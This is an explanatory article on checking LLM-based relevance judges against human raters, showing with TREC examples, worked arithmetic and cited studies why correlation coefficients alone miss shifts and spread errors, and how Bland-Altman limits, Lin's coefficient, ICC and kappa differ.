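# Validating automated relevance scores against human raters: what a correlation shows about replacing them

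## What relevance scores are for, and what replacing human raters means

A relevance score is a number or grade for how well a text answers a query or serves some other stated purpose. Search engine companies use these scores to test whether a change has improved their results and to train their ranking software. Researchers working on automatic summaries or question-answering programs use them to compare models. For decades, people assigned the scores, including trained assessors, hired crowd workers and sometimes the searchers themselves. Since about 2023, a growing share has come from large language models, which receive the query, the text and a grading scale and return a grade. To justify the switch, researchers usually collect human ratings for a sample, compute their correlation with the model's ratings and, if it is high, let the model score everything else. Whether a high correlation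 is enough to justify that last step is disputed, and the answer depends largely on what the scores are for.

The Text Retrieval Conference, or TREC, is a yearly exercise in which research groups run their search systems on the same queries and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has assessors grade the results. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, use as their running example a query about a person interested in how sport affects society: how much athletes earn, who gets to take part, the influence on culture, the business side, and how equipment, training and mindset shape athletes and the popularity of different sports. The organisers split this query into nine narrower topics, and the assessors graded passages from 0 to 4 by how many of the topics they covered. A passage gets 0 if it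 is unrelated to the query, 1 if it has only general information, 2 if it covers one topic, 3 if it covers two or three, and 4 if it covers four or more.

One passage, from an essay on sport and the Olympic movement, describes sport as a mirror of a society's values and ends with an advertisement for an essay-writing service. It covers one topic, the effect on society, and has a grade of 2. Another reads like a course outline and discusses college scholarships, racial integration and the money in professional and college sport. It covers four topics and has a grade of 4.

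Each pairing of the query with a passage is an *item*, and each item gets one score. A *system* is a search engine, model or method, and its quality is the average score of the items it produced. (Search researchers usually give more weight to items near the top of the list, but the principle is the same.) Each automated score is compared with a *human reference*, which is one human rating of the item or the average of several.

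### What an automated scorer consists of

An automated scorer is any program that gives relevance scores in place of a person. Most are now LLM judges, which are large language models working from written instructions. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) describes a short, complete example, a toolkit built to reproduce a labelling method from Microsoft's search engine Bing. The toolkit has four parts. The rubric defines the grades 0 to 3 in almost the same words that TREC's human assessors received. The prompt contains the rubric, the query and the passage, with instructions to consider what the searcher probably wanted, how well the passage matches that, and how trustworthy the passage is. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, set to return its most likely output instead of a random draw. The fourth part is the output format, in which the model writes a whole number after a fixed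 marker and the program takes that number as the score.

The last part is mostly trivial. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, the Microsoft paper behind the Bing method, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) discarded only 90 of 96,000 outputs because the program could not read them.

The prompt's wording matters much more. The same team wrote 42 paraphrases of their best prompt and compared each version's labels with those of TREC assessors on 3,000 documents. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The paraphrases ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, and the team could not predict from the wording which would do well. A validation study therefore tests one combination of prompt, rubric, model and settings. Rewording the prompt or moving to a newer model creates a different scorer, to which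 the earlier coefficient does not apply.

A prompt can also unintentionally change what is being measured. The prompt for the 2025 sport query lowers the grade by one level if a passage contains some irrelevant material, and by two if it contains a lot. The assessors' scale, as Upadhyay and colleagues describe it, counts topics and has no such deduction. A model that followed the prompt correctly could therefore give the Olympic passage a 1 because of its advertisement, while an assessor who followed the scale correctly would give it a 2.

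An automated scorer can also be an executable program instead of a prompted model, as *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) proposes. The paper's instructions include definitions of the grades, how often TREC assessors had used each one in the past (from 64% for grade 0 down to 6% for grade 3), and examples that assessors had graded. Everything below about correlation applies to such programs as much as to LLM judges, because the comparison with people uses only the scores.

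### Why people want to replace the raters

Human rating is slow and expensive at the scale search evaluation needs. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an earlier TREC evaluation with just 50 queries. The participating systems returned more than 86,000 documents to judge, which took assessors over 700 hours and cost about 15,000 dollars. Each judgment was already hurried and cheap, at roughly half a minute and 17 cents, so the expense came from the number of documents. When Faggioli and colleagues had GPT-3.5 regrade a newer TREC collection in February 2023, they paid about one cent per judgment, compared with 25 cents per human judgment in a task of similar scope.

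Microsoft's figures for Bing support the same conclusion. Thomas and colleagues estimated that labelling with GPT-4 cost a twentieth as much as using the company's typical crowd workers, with ten times the throughput. Measured against the preferences of real searchers, the model was also 28% more accurate than those workers. Microsoft's own employees were 24% more accurate than the crowd workers, at eight times the crowd's cost. These figures come from one company, and the team warns that they depend on its contracts and training. Still, they show that saving money is only one reason to use a language model. Bing had been using language models, together with expert human labellers, for most of its offline measurements since late 2022.

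Because automated scores need little human labor, they also permit studies that nobody would otherwise carry out. At TREC 2025 the NIST assessors had time for only the three highest-priority submissions from each research group, and the human-judged results cover 22 of the 105 queries. A model can score the other 83, but there are no human grades to check those scores against. Anyone who replaces raters is usually in this position, because automated scores are most useful where human grades are missing.

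### The usual validation study

Suppose a research group has 20,000 query–passage pairs to score but only enough money for human ratings of 300. Two or three people rate each of the 300 pairs the group draws on the 0 to 4 scale, and the average of their ratings becomes the human reference. The group then runs its scorer on the same pairs, often after trying several prompts and models and keeping the best. It computes Pearson's r, which measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, or Spearman's ρ, which does the same for their ranks. Both run from −1 to 1. If the coefficient is, say, 0.8, the group reports it and uses the scorer for the remaining 19,700 pairs, which no person will rate.

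Many groups skip the first two steps and use a public benchmark that already has human ratings. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) say that early work established LLM judges in this way. Researchers showed that the models' scores correlated with human scores in a few well-known collections, and others took up the models for all sorts of tasks. Measurement theorists call this kind of support convergent validity, meaning that a new measure gains credibility because it correlates with an older one that people already accept. The argument is respectable, but it depends entirely on the validity of the older measure and provides no direct evidence about texts unlike those in the benchmark.

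A later paper by some of the same researchers, *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), makes this limitation explicit. It describes the common workflow much as above, from choosing the criteria and tuning the judge to scoring all the cases and reporting a correlation with some reference. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the final check covers only one aspect of validity, whether the scores agree with the chosen reference. They propose a long list of questions for the researcher to answer, and among the first are what the scores are for and who will use them.

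Papers often omit even the single check. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. 2025 was the first year in which more papers used an LLM judge (46%) than human evaluation (43%), but only 16% of that year's papers checked the judge against people.

### Three purposes of replacement

Replacing human raters means using automated scores for a stated purpose where one would otherwise have collected human ratings. Validation studies tend to leave out the purpose. Relevance scores have three quite different uses, and an error that ruins one may be harmless in another.

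Some users need the **label of each item**. A company may delete every passage graded below 2 from its answers, or a developer may train a ranking model on the grades. A good average doesn't correct a mistake on an individual passage. Deleting passages below a cut-off requires grades at the right level, while for training a ranker it is often enough that the better of two passages gets the higher score. In *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) compare automated scorers by order because language models tend to give higher grades than people do, and a comparison of raw grades would mostly reflect that difference.

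Others want a **ranking of systems**. This is the classic use at TREC, where the organisers average each system's scores over many items to see which system comes first. The individual grades don't need to be right, because random errors largely cancel in an average over thousands of items, and the order stays the same if every grade is half a point too high. But errors that affect some systems more than others can change the order.

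The third use is **estimating an average or a difference**, such as the share of a collection that is relevant or how much better a new search engine is than the old one. The size of the scores matters here. If every score is too high by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, but the estimated average is too high by that amount.

Suppose human raters would give system A an average of 2.0 and system B an average of 2.4.

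| Error in the automated scores | Single items | Order of A and B | Average of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every score 0.5 too high | Wrong level, right order | Right | 2.9 instead of 2.4 | Right |
| Large random errors, many items | Often wrong | Very probably right | Nearly right | Nearly right |
| All distances from 2.0 halved | Mostly wrong level, right order | Right | 2.2 instead of 2.4 | 0.2 instead of 0.4 |
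| Only A's scores 0.5 too high | Wrong for A | Reversed | Right | A ahead by 0.1 instead of B by 0.4 |

The survey by Yang and colleagues is an example of the third purpose. Instead of reading the thousands of papers themselves, the researchers had language models answer yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it included a human evaluation, and calculated the survey's percentages from the answers. As a check, researchers annotated 110 of the papers by hand. On the question about human evaluation, the final automated answers matched the human ones 90% of the time. Almost all the errors were false alarms, and a quarter of the papers the models flagged had no human evaluation. A raw count from that sample would therefore have been about a third too high, even though many people would accept 90% agreement for single labels. The published figures should be better, because the team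 later dropped the kinds of paper that caused many of the false alarms.

TREC 2025 is the opposite case, in which the individual labels look poor and the ranking looks good. Upadhyay and colleagues compared the ranking of systems under automated grades with the ranking under human grades and judged the automated method "a reliable run-level surrogate", where a *run* is TREC's word for one system's submitted results. In a separate task, research groups submitted their own automated labels, and the best of the 36 submissions reached agreement fractions with the assessors' labels of only 0.30 to 0.34. The two results concern different scorers, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, they support replacing human scores with automated ones for ranking systems, and give little support for doing so for individual items.

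Even "ranking systems" can be too broad a description of what the labels are for, because measures of search quality combine them using different formulas. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) cites work on Brazilian collections in which the same automated labels reproduced the human ranking of systems under some standard measures but not under others.

Researchers in search evaluation disagree about whether automated relevance judgments can replace human ones. Upadhyay and co-workers analysed the systems submitted to TREC in 2024 and concluded that automated judgments can replace fully manual ones for measuring how well whole systems perform. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, rejected that conclusion and pointed out that Faggioli and colleagues had decided against replacement nearly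 two years earlier on similar evidence. Both sides had seen high correlations between automated and human rankings. They disagree partly because they had different purposes in mind. Upadhyay and co-workers ranked existing systems, whereas Clarke and Dietz were mainly concerned with benchmarks for testing systems not yet built.

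## What Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients measure and what they ignore

Validation studies often report Pearson's r or Spearman's ρ, sometimes alongside other measures such as the share of exact matches. Both coefficients measure how consistently two sets of scores rise and fall together. Neither measures whether the scores are equal, so an automated scorer can have a perfect coefficient without ever giving the same score as the human raters. Depending on the purpose, this can be harmless or make the coefficient nearly useless.

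### Pearson's r

Let x₁, x₂, … xₙ be the human scores of n items and y₁, y₂, … yₙ the automated scores of the same items, with averages x̄ and ȳ. Then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

where Σ means adding up over all items. Each bracket is the distance of a score above or below its own average. The product on the top line is positive if people and the scorer both put an item above average, or both below, and negative if they put it on opposite sides. The bottom line depends only on how widely each set of scores is spread, and it keeps the result between −1 and 1. The value 1 occurs only if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line when one plots y against x. Any rising line will do, not just the line y = x on which the two scores are equal.

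Suppose someone replaces every automated score y with a + by, where b is positive. The average becomes a + bȳ, so a cancels out of each score's distance from the average, and that distance is multiplied by b. The numerator of r is therefore multiplied by b, and so is the denominator, because √b² = b, which leaves r unchanged. A researcher can thus correlate scores from 0 to 100 with grades from 0 to 3 without converting either, but r contains no information about whether the automated scores are too high, too low, too spread out or too bunched.

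Pearson's r describes how well automated scores predict human scores after the best-fitting straight line is used to convert one into the other. The remaining errors have a standard deviation √(1 − r²) times that of the human scores. This factor is 0.6 for r = 0.8 and still 0.31 for r = 0.95.

### Spearman's ρ and tied ranks

Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on the ranks of the scores. If no two items in a set have the same score, this simplifies to

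ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of item i. Since only ranks enter the formula, ρ stays the same under any change that preserves the order of the scores, however uneven.

Suppose people score five passages 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the automated scorer gives them 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 4. The order is identical, so Spearman's ρ is 1. Pearson's r is about 0.75, because its numerator is 8.2 and its denominator is √(10 × 11.908), or about 10.9. The last passage contributes 6.16 of the 8.2. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) explains that Pearson's coefficient mainly weights observations far from the average, while Spearman's gives equal weight to the whole distribution.

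Spearman's ρ gives every step in rank equal weight, which is a drawback when many items are nearly alike. Suppose the averages of several raters are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 4, and the scorer gives 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 4. Both sets of scores mark four passages as irrelevant and one as excellent, and r is 0.99. But the scorer has reversed the order of the four irrelevant passages, so ρ is 0. Rounding both sets to whole grades raises ρ to 1. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* compares language models' ratings of words with human ones, and computes both coefficients on both the original and the rounded human averages.

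Ties are normal on a scale with four or five grades, and tied items usually get the average of the ranks they occupy. For example, the human grades 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 get the ranks 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5, 5.5, 5.5, 7.5, 7.5. The short formula for Spearman's coefficient is not exact when there are ties, but applying Pearson's formula to these ranks gives the correct value.

Ties in the human grades also limit how high ρ can go when the scorer makes finer distinctions than people do. Even if a scorer that gives decimals never places a passage above one that people graded higher, it still ranks passages that people left tied, which lowers ρ. With many items, the highest possible value is √(1 − Σp³), where p is the share of items at each human grade. If people use four grades equally often, that is 0.97. With the mix of grades that TREC assessors used in the past, most of them 0, it is about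 0.85. With yes-or-no labels and one relevant passage in ten, it is only 0.52, although the scorer separates the two groups perfectly. If the scorer instead gave whole grades that matched the human ones, ρ would be 1 in all three cases.

Kendall's τ-b, a version of τ for tied data, has the same difficulty. It takes the number of pairs that the two sets of scores put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by √(pairs untied in the first set × pairs untied in the second). In the last case it can reach only 0.42. Anyone comparing coefficients from two studies should check how finely each scorer graded.

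### A scorer that is always one point too high

The table compares three scorers on eight passages that people graded 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, and 3. The first scores every passage one point above the human grade, the second halves each grade's distance from the average, and the third matches the human average but makes scattered errors.

| Automated scores | r and ρ | Exact matches | Mean absolute error | Passages at grade 2 or above (people: 4 of 8) |
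|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 1 | 0 of 8 | 1 | 6 of 8 |
| 0.75, 0.75, 1.25, 1.25, 1.75, 1.75, 2.25, 2.25 | 1 | 0 of 8 | 0.5 | 2 of 8 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.8 | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 4 of 8 |

The mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between the automated and human scores, regardless of direction. For deleting passages below grade 2, the third scorer is the best of the three uncorrected, although it has the lowest correlation. Subtracting a point from every score would make the first scorer perfect, but one has to look at the scores themselves to know that, because the coefficient is 1 with or without the correction.

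A short identity shows what correlation leaves out. If s_x and s_y are the standard deviations of the human and automated scores (dividing by n), then

average squared difference = (x̄ − ȳ)² + (s_x − s_y)² + 2s_x s_y(1 − r)

The first term is the shift, the second is the difference in spread, and the third is the scatter around a straight line. Only the third term depends on r. For the first scorer, the terms are 1, 0 and 0. For the second scorer they are 0, 0.31 and 0, and for the third scorer they are 0, 0 and 0.5.

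Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reported a shift of this kind in *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*. They had a language model write advice for Japanese rice farmers and revise it ten times. Twelve crop scientists and 14 LLM judges then scored all 11 versions on seven criteria. The judges' scores were 1.4 to 2.3 points higher than the scientists' on every criterion, but they mostly kept the same order, with ρ between 0.58 and 0.90. Both groups' scores peaked around the third or fourth revision, so Yamaguchi and colleagues concluded that, after some screening, such judges can show when to stop revising. They advise against treating the scores as absolute values.

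A shift in scores matters most when a fixed threshold decides the outcome. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), an LLM judge marked answers to German law exam questions out of 100, with 50 as the pass mark. Its marks had an r of 0.76 with human marks. On the largest set of exam cases, one model's answers averaged 44.6 points and passed 26% of the time, while another's averaged 51.5 and passed 50% of the time. Going by that comparison, adding seven points to every mark could roughly double the first model's pass rate without changing r or ρ.

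A coefficient can also be high despite a large error on one system. *FindLink* (2026) compares human and automated averages for 12 systems on a scale from 0 to 5 and reports r = 0.958. One of the 12, Hunyuan-7B, averaged 3.48 from the human reviewers and 2.25 from the LLM judge.

### Bland and Altman's limits of agreement

Medical researchers faced this problem long before language models existed, when they wanted to replace an established instrument with a cheaper or less invasive one. In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (1986), Bland and Altman objected to correlating the readings of the two instruments. Their main point, as above, was that r measures the strength of a relation and is 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line. For example, callipers that measure a fold of skin record two thicknesses of fat. Their readings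 correlate perfectly with the single thickness but are twice as large, so the two measurements can't be mixed in one dataset.

Bland and Altman add that a significance test is irrelevant, because a small p-value shows only that the two methods are related, and it would be astonishing if two methods designed to measure the same thing were not. The same applies to p-values reported with the correlation between an LLM judge and human raters. Bland and Altman also note that r rises with the range of the sample, so it depends partly on which items one picks.

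Their own data come from 17 colleagues and relatives of Bland, who blew into a large and a small version of a meter for peak breathing flow. The correlation between the two meters' readings was 0.94. To measure agreement, Bland and Altman calculated the mean d and standard deviation s of the differences between each person's two readings. The mean difference was only −2.1 litres per minute, but s was 38.8. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of them lie between d − 2s and d + 2s, which Bland and Altman call the limits of agreement. Here the limits were −79.7 and 75.5, so the small meter could read about 80 litres per minute above or below the large one, which they considered unacceptable for treating patients.

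The user must decide how large a difference would be tolerable, ideally before seeing the data. The method also requires a plot of each difference against the average of the two scores, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the mean. The halving scorer in the table has a mean difference of zero, but it scores the worst passages 0.75 too high and the best 0.75 too low, so the points on its plot would slope.

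The method suits relevance grades less well than measurements in litres per minute. Differences between whole-number grades are also whole numbers, and at the ends of the scale a scorer can err in only one direction. Because so few differences are possible, counting how often the scorer is one grade too high, two grades too high and so on may be more informative than the limits. *MAASAI* (2026), which presents an AI system for analysing astronomical data, reports figures of this kind when comparing human reviewers with an LLM judge, including the share of exact matches and the share of scores within one point, alongside ρ and τ-b.

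The limits also have sampling error, and the standard error of each is about √(3s²/n). With 17 people, the confidence interval for the lower limit ran from −114 to −45. With 300 query–passage pairs, the standard error would be about a tenth of s, which is precise enough for most decisions.

### Error and bias beside the correlation

The mean signed difference d, which Bland and Altman call bias, is the simplest of these measures and the most useful for estimating an average. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports it with r, ρ and mean absolute error. In that study, nine people and two small, locally run language models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 answers from 0 to 100.

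| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| r (95% interval) | 0.275 (0.145 to 0.405) | 0.340 (0.178 to 0.491) |
| ρ | 0.258 | 0.303 |
| Mean absolute error (95% interval) | 27.7 (25.7 to 29.9) | 18.6 (17.0 to 20.5) |
| Mean signed difference (95% interval) | +23.0 (20.3 to 25.7) | +9.5 (7.0 to 12.0) |

The intervals for r overlap so much that 300 answers are too few to tell which judge correlates better with people. The intervals for error and bias are far apart, so Qwen2.5-7B's scores are clearly closer to the human ones. On the 60 answers to instruction-following tasks, LLaMA-3-8B has the higher correlation (0.462 against 0.154) but also the larger error (24.6 points against 16.4). Subtracting 23 points from all of LLaMA-3-8B's scores would correct its average but leave its overall correlation at 0.275, so the scores would still be a poor guide to single answers.

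### Lin's coefficient and the intraclass correlation

Some researchers prefer one number that, unlike r, falls when the scores are shifted or stretched. Lin's concordance coefficient, from 1989, is

2 s_xy / [s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²]

where s_xy is the covariance, the top line of Pearson's formula divided by n. It is 1 only if every pair of scores is equal. For the scorer that is always one point too high, the covariance and both variances are 1.25, so the result is 2.5/3.5, or about 0.71. The halving scorer gets 0.8, and so does the one with scattered errors. Lin's coefficient equals r multiplied by a factor that is at most 1 and shrinks as the averages or spreads of the two sets move apart.

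The intraclass correlation, or ICC, does much the same for any number of raters. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the version for the absolute agreement of single raters:

ICC = (MS_I − MS_E) / [MS_I + (k − 1)MS_E + (k/n)(MS_R − MS_E)]

Here n is the number of items and k the number of raters. MS_I measures how much scores vary between items, MS_R how much they vary between raters, and MS_E the variation that remains. In the one-point example, there are eight items and two raters, MS_I is 20/7, MS_R is 4 and MS_E is 0, so the formula gives 0.74. Lin's coefficient is slightly lower, at 0.71, because it divides by n where this formula divides by n − 1. The "consistency" version of the ICC leaves out the differences between raters and gives 1 in the same example. If a paper doesn't name the version it reports, readers can't tell whether its ICC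 counts those differences.

Li and colleagues tested whether the rating scale affects agreement between human and model scores. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The ICC between the students' average and the models' average was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on the 0–10 scale and 0.840 on the 0–100 scale. Li and colleagues therefore recommend the 0–5 scale, but results on two benchmarks weaken that recommendation. The 0–100 scale did better on a benchmark of sentence similarity, and the 0–10 scale did better on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions to chatbots.

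If the scale given in the prompt affected only how a model's scores were expressed, the scores would agree perfectly after conversion to a common scale. For sentence similarity, the intraclass correlation (ICC) of the same model across the three scales averaged about 0.94, but for MT-Bench it averaged 0.74, and for the weakest model it was 0.48. Changing the scale in the prompt can therefore change which items get the better scores, and rescaling the scores afterwards can't undo that.

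The study also shows why an ICC should not be read as a measure of the size of errors. On the 0–5 scale, MT-Bench had the smallest average error of the six benchmarks, 8.5% of the scale, but an ICC of only 0.517. Sentence similarity had a larger error, 10.2%, and an ICC of 0.905. Li and colleagues explain that an ICC compares the disagreement with the variation between items. If all the answers are of similar quality, even small errors produce a low coefficient. Lin's coefficient and r behave the same way.

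### Kappa, and how much agreement is chance

Cohen's κ applies to grades as categories. Its formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of items that get the same grade from both sides, and p_e is the share one would expect if each side kept its own mix of grades but handed them out at random. In the one-point example p_o is 0. People use each of the grades 0 to 3 a quarter of the time, and the scorer does the same with 1 to 4, so they would coincide by chance at grades 1, 2 and 3. That makes p_e 3 × 1/16, or 0.1875, and κ is −0.1875/0.8125, about −0.23. A scorer that orders the passages perfectly thus agrees with people less often than chance.

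This seems too harsh, since being one grade off is better than being three off. Quadratic weighted kappa weights each miss by the square of its size, and in the example it is 0.71, the same as Lin's coefficient. The two formulas are identical for numerical grades, so weighted kappa cannot exceed r on the same data if r is positive. The figures in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a synthesis of 65 studies, are consistent with this. Thirty-eight of the studies supplied weighted kappas and 22 supplied correlations. The correlations were slightly higher overall, and many were between 0.5 and 0.8.

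Kappa has a well-known weakness when nearly all items belong in one category. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) reports that two people marking a model's answers to open mathematics questions agreed 70% of the time, with a κ of 0. This can happen if one of them marks every answer as correct and the other marks 70% as correct, because chance agreement is then also 70%. With few items or a lopsided mix of grades, a low κ may reflect the mix more than the raters.

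The largest comparison of κ with raw agreement is *Reliability without Validity* (2026) by Norman, Rivera and Hughes. They tested 21 language models as judges on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a judge picks the better of two chatbot answers or declares a tie. All 21 models had a κ at least 33 percentage points below their raw agreement with people. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with people 84.9% of the time and had a κ of 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they estimate at about a third when there are three possible verdicts.

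The correction for chance explains only part of the gap between the raw agreement of 85% and the κ of 0.511. If chance agreement (p_e) is one third, raw agreement of 85% would give a κ of about 0.78. The rest of the gap probably arises because the raw figure leaves out all comparisons that people declared a tie, while κ is computed on all three verdicts. With the same p_e, a κ of 0.511 would mean that Gemini agreed with people on about 67% of all comparisons. On that estimate, roughly half of the gap comes from leaving out the ties, which are presumably hard for the judges, and half from the correction for chance.

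The gap also depends on the judge. On JudgeBench, where one of two answers is objectively correct, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the labels 96% of the time and had a gap of 8 points, while GPT-4o agreed 67% of the time and had a gap of 36. When two verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is a half and κ is twice the raw agreement minus 1, so the gap equals the judge's error rate. Norman and colleagues are right that a raw figure of 85% can mean several things, but a reader needs to know which items the figure includes as well as the κ.

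### Yes-or-no labels

Many evaluations use only yes-or-no labels, such as whether a passage is relevant or whether an answer meets a criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, point out that Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ, Kendall's τ-b, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all equal on such labels.

The reason is easiest to see for r and ρ. With only two distinct values, all the zeros share one average rank and all the ones share another. Going from scores to ranks is therefore just adding a constant and multiplying by a positive one, which leaves r unchanged. For τ-b, a pair of items is in the same order if it combines a "yes" from both sides with a "no" from both sides, and in the opposite order if it combines the two kinds of error. If a and d are the numbers of items on which both say yes and both say no, and b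 and c are the numbers of the two kinds of error, all five coefficients come to

(ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

A paper that lists r = 0.41, ρ = 0.41 and τ-b = 0.41 for yes-or-no labels has one piece of evidence, not three.

Rao and Callison-Burch reviewed 24 papers on LLM judges and similar evaluators to see how common the problem is. The papers that reported several correlations side by side did so for graded scores, where the coefficients do differ. For yes-or-no labels and pairwise choices, the papers mostly reported accuracy, F1 or κ. CheckEval, one of the 24, collects yes-or-no answers from its judge but adds them up before computing correlations. The survey thus gives little sign that researchers often make this mistake. Almost none of the papers, however, explained how they had treated ties, refusals and unusable outputs.

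How one treats a third verdict, such as "cannot assess", affects the results. In a made-up example with 100 items, κ is 0.416 if one drops the 30 items that received this verdict from either side, 0.394 if one counts it as a "no", and 0.370 if one keeps it as a separate category.

On yes-or-no labels, κ adds some information to the common value of the five, because it equals that value if the judge says yes as often as people do and is otherwise closer to zero. The difference can be small. In another of Rao and Callison-Burch's examples, people say yes to 50 of 100 items and the judge to 60, and κ is 0.40 while r is 0.41. κ and r also don't show whether the judge or people say yes more often. If the judge wrongly accepts 20 items and wrongly rejects 10, both have the same values as if it wrongly accepted 10 and rejected 20. The estimated share of relevant items would be ten points too high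 in the first case and ten points too low in the second. For this reason, Rao and Callison-Burch ask authors to print the four counts.

### Which measure suits which purpose

| Measure | Effect of a constant shift | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| ρ, τ-b | None | Labels of which only the order matters, as in training a ranking model |
| r | None | Ranking systems by their averages, if the errors are alike for all systems |
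| Mean signed difference | Equals the shift | Estimating an average or, system by system, a difference |
| Limits of agreement, mean absolute error | Moves the limits, usually raises the error | Single labels on a fine numerical scale |
| Lin's coefficient, ICC for absolute agreement | Lowers them | A one-number summary for numerical labels |
| κ with the table of counts | Usually lowers κ, shows in the counts | Labels in categories, or with a cut-off |

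Correlation is the right choice when nobody will use the scores' absolute values, such as when training a ranking model or picking the best of several drafts, as in the rice-farming study. With κ or Lin's coefficient, a developer could wrongly reject a scorer that ranks perfectly but always scores one point too high.

A scorer can put passages in the right order and still rank systems wrongly, because systems are compared by their average scores. Suppose a scorer gives 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 4 to passages that people grade 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. System A returns two passages of grade 3, and system B returns one of grade 4 and one of grade 0. People would give A an average of 3 and B an average of 2. The scorer gives A 0.3 and B 2, which reverses the result even though ρ is 1. This cannot happen when r is exactly 1, because a rising straight line preserves the order of averages. An r below 1 does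 not guarantee that order.

Estimating a difference also requires the automated scores to have the right spread. One can check this from the slope of a straight line fitted to predict the automated scores from the human ones. For the halving scorer, the slope is 0.5.

The choice of measure may matter less when choosing among several judges. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) compares seven language models by r, κ and a related coefficient, Krippendorff's α, and finds broadly similar patterns. The measure matters more when deciding whether even the best judge is good enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies that correlated judges' scores with those of medical experts and finds coefficients from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. The review advises readers to interpret correlation and agreement separately. If a hospital withheld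 every automated summary below a fixed score, it could not tell from any of those 13 coefficients how many unsafe summaries would get through.

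## How the choice of test items changes the coefficient

The 13 coefficients in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* range from 0.40 to 0.94. Some of the judges were surely better than others, but the test items also affect the coefficient. In one study from the review, Claude Opus 4.6 had a κ of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 when it checked altered versions of those concepts.

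A coefficient describes a scorer on a particular set of items. It depends heavily on how much the items differ in relevance and on whether they come from one query or several. With a small sample, it also depends on chance.

### The spread of the human scores

Bland and Altman noted that r rises with the range of the sample, and a formula from psychological testing shows by how much. Let r be the correlation in a varied set of items. In a more uniform set, where the standard deviation of the human scores is only u times as large, the correlation is

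r′ = ru / √[1 + r²(u² − 1)]

For r = 0.80 and u = 0.5, that is 0.40/√0.52, or about 0.55.

To derive the formula, suppose that each automated score y equals a + bx plus a random error, where x is the human score. Then r² is the share of the variance of y that comes from bx, and 1 − r² is the share that comes from the errors. In the more uniform set, the variance of bx shrinks to u² times its old value, while the variance of the errors stays the same. The share that comes from bx is then r²u² / (r²u² + 1 − r²), and its square root is r′. The scorer is as accurate as before, but its errors are larger relative to the differences between items.

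The formula also works for a more varied set, with u above 1. A scorer with r = 0.80 would get 0.94 if the spread of the human scores doubled and 0.41 if it fell to a third. One scorer could therefore produce almost the whole range of coefficients in the healthcare review. This may not explain the range, since the 13 studies used different judges, tasks and rubrics. But according to the review, the variation may reflect study design and reporting rather than the judges' ability.

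The formula is exact only if the relation between human and automated scores is a straight line over the whole range, the errors are equally large at every human grade, and the two sets differ only because items were selected by their human scores. If items were selected by their automated scores instead, the formula works with the human and automated scores swapped. Relevance grades meet these conditions only roughly, partly because errors at the ends of the scale can go in only one direction.

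Passages that are obviously irrelevant raise the correlation, and a researcher can easily include too many of them by drawing passages at random from a large collection. Suppose a sample has 150 of a search engine's top results. Human raters give the grades 1, 2 and 3 to 50 passages each, the scorer also uses each grade 50 times, and the correlation between their grades is 0.5. Now add 150 passages on unrelated subjects, which both the raters and the scorer grade 0. The correlation rises to 0.875, although the scorer is no better at telling a good passage from a mediocre one.

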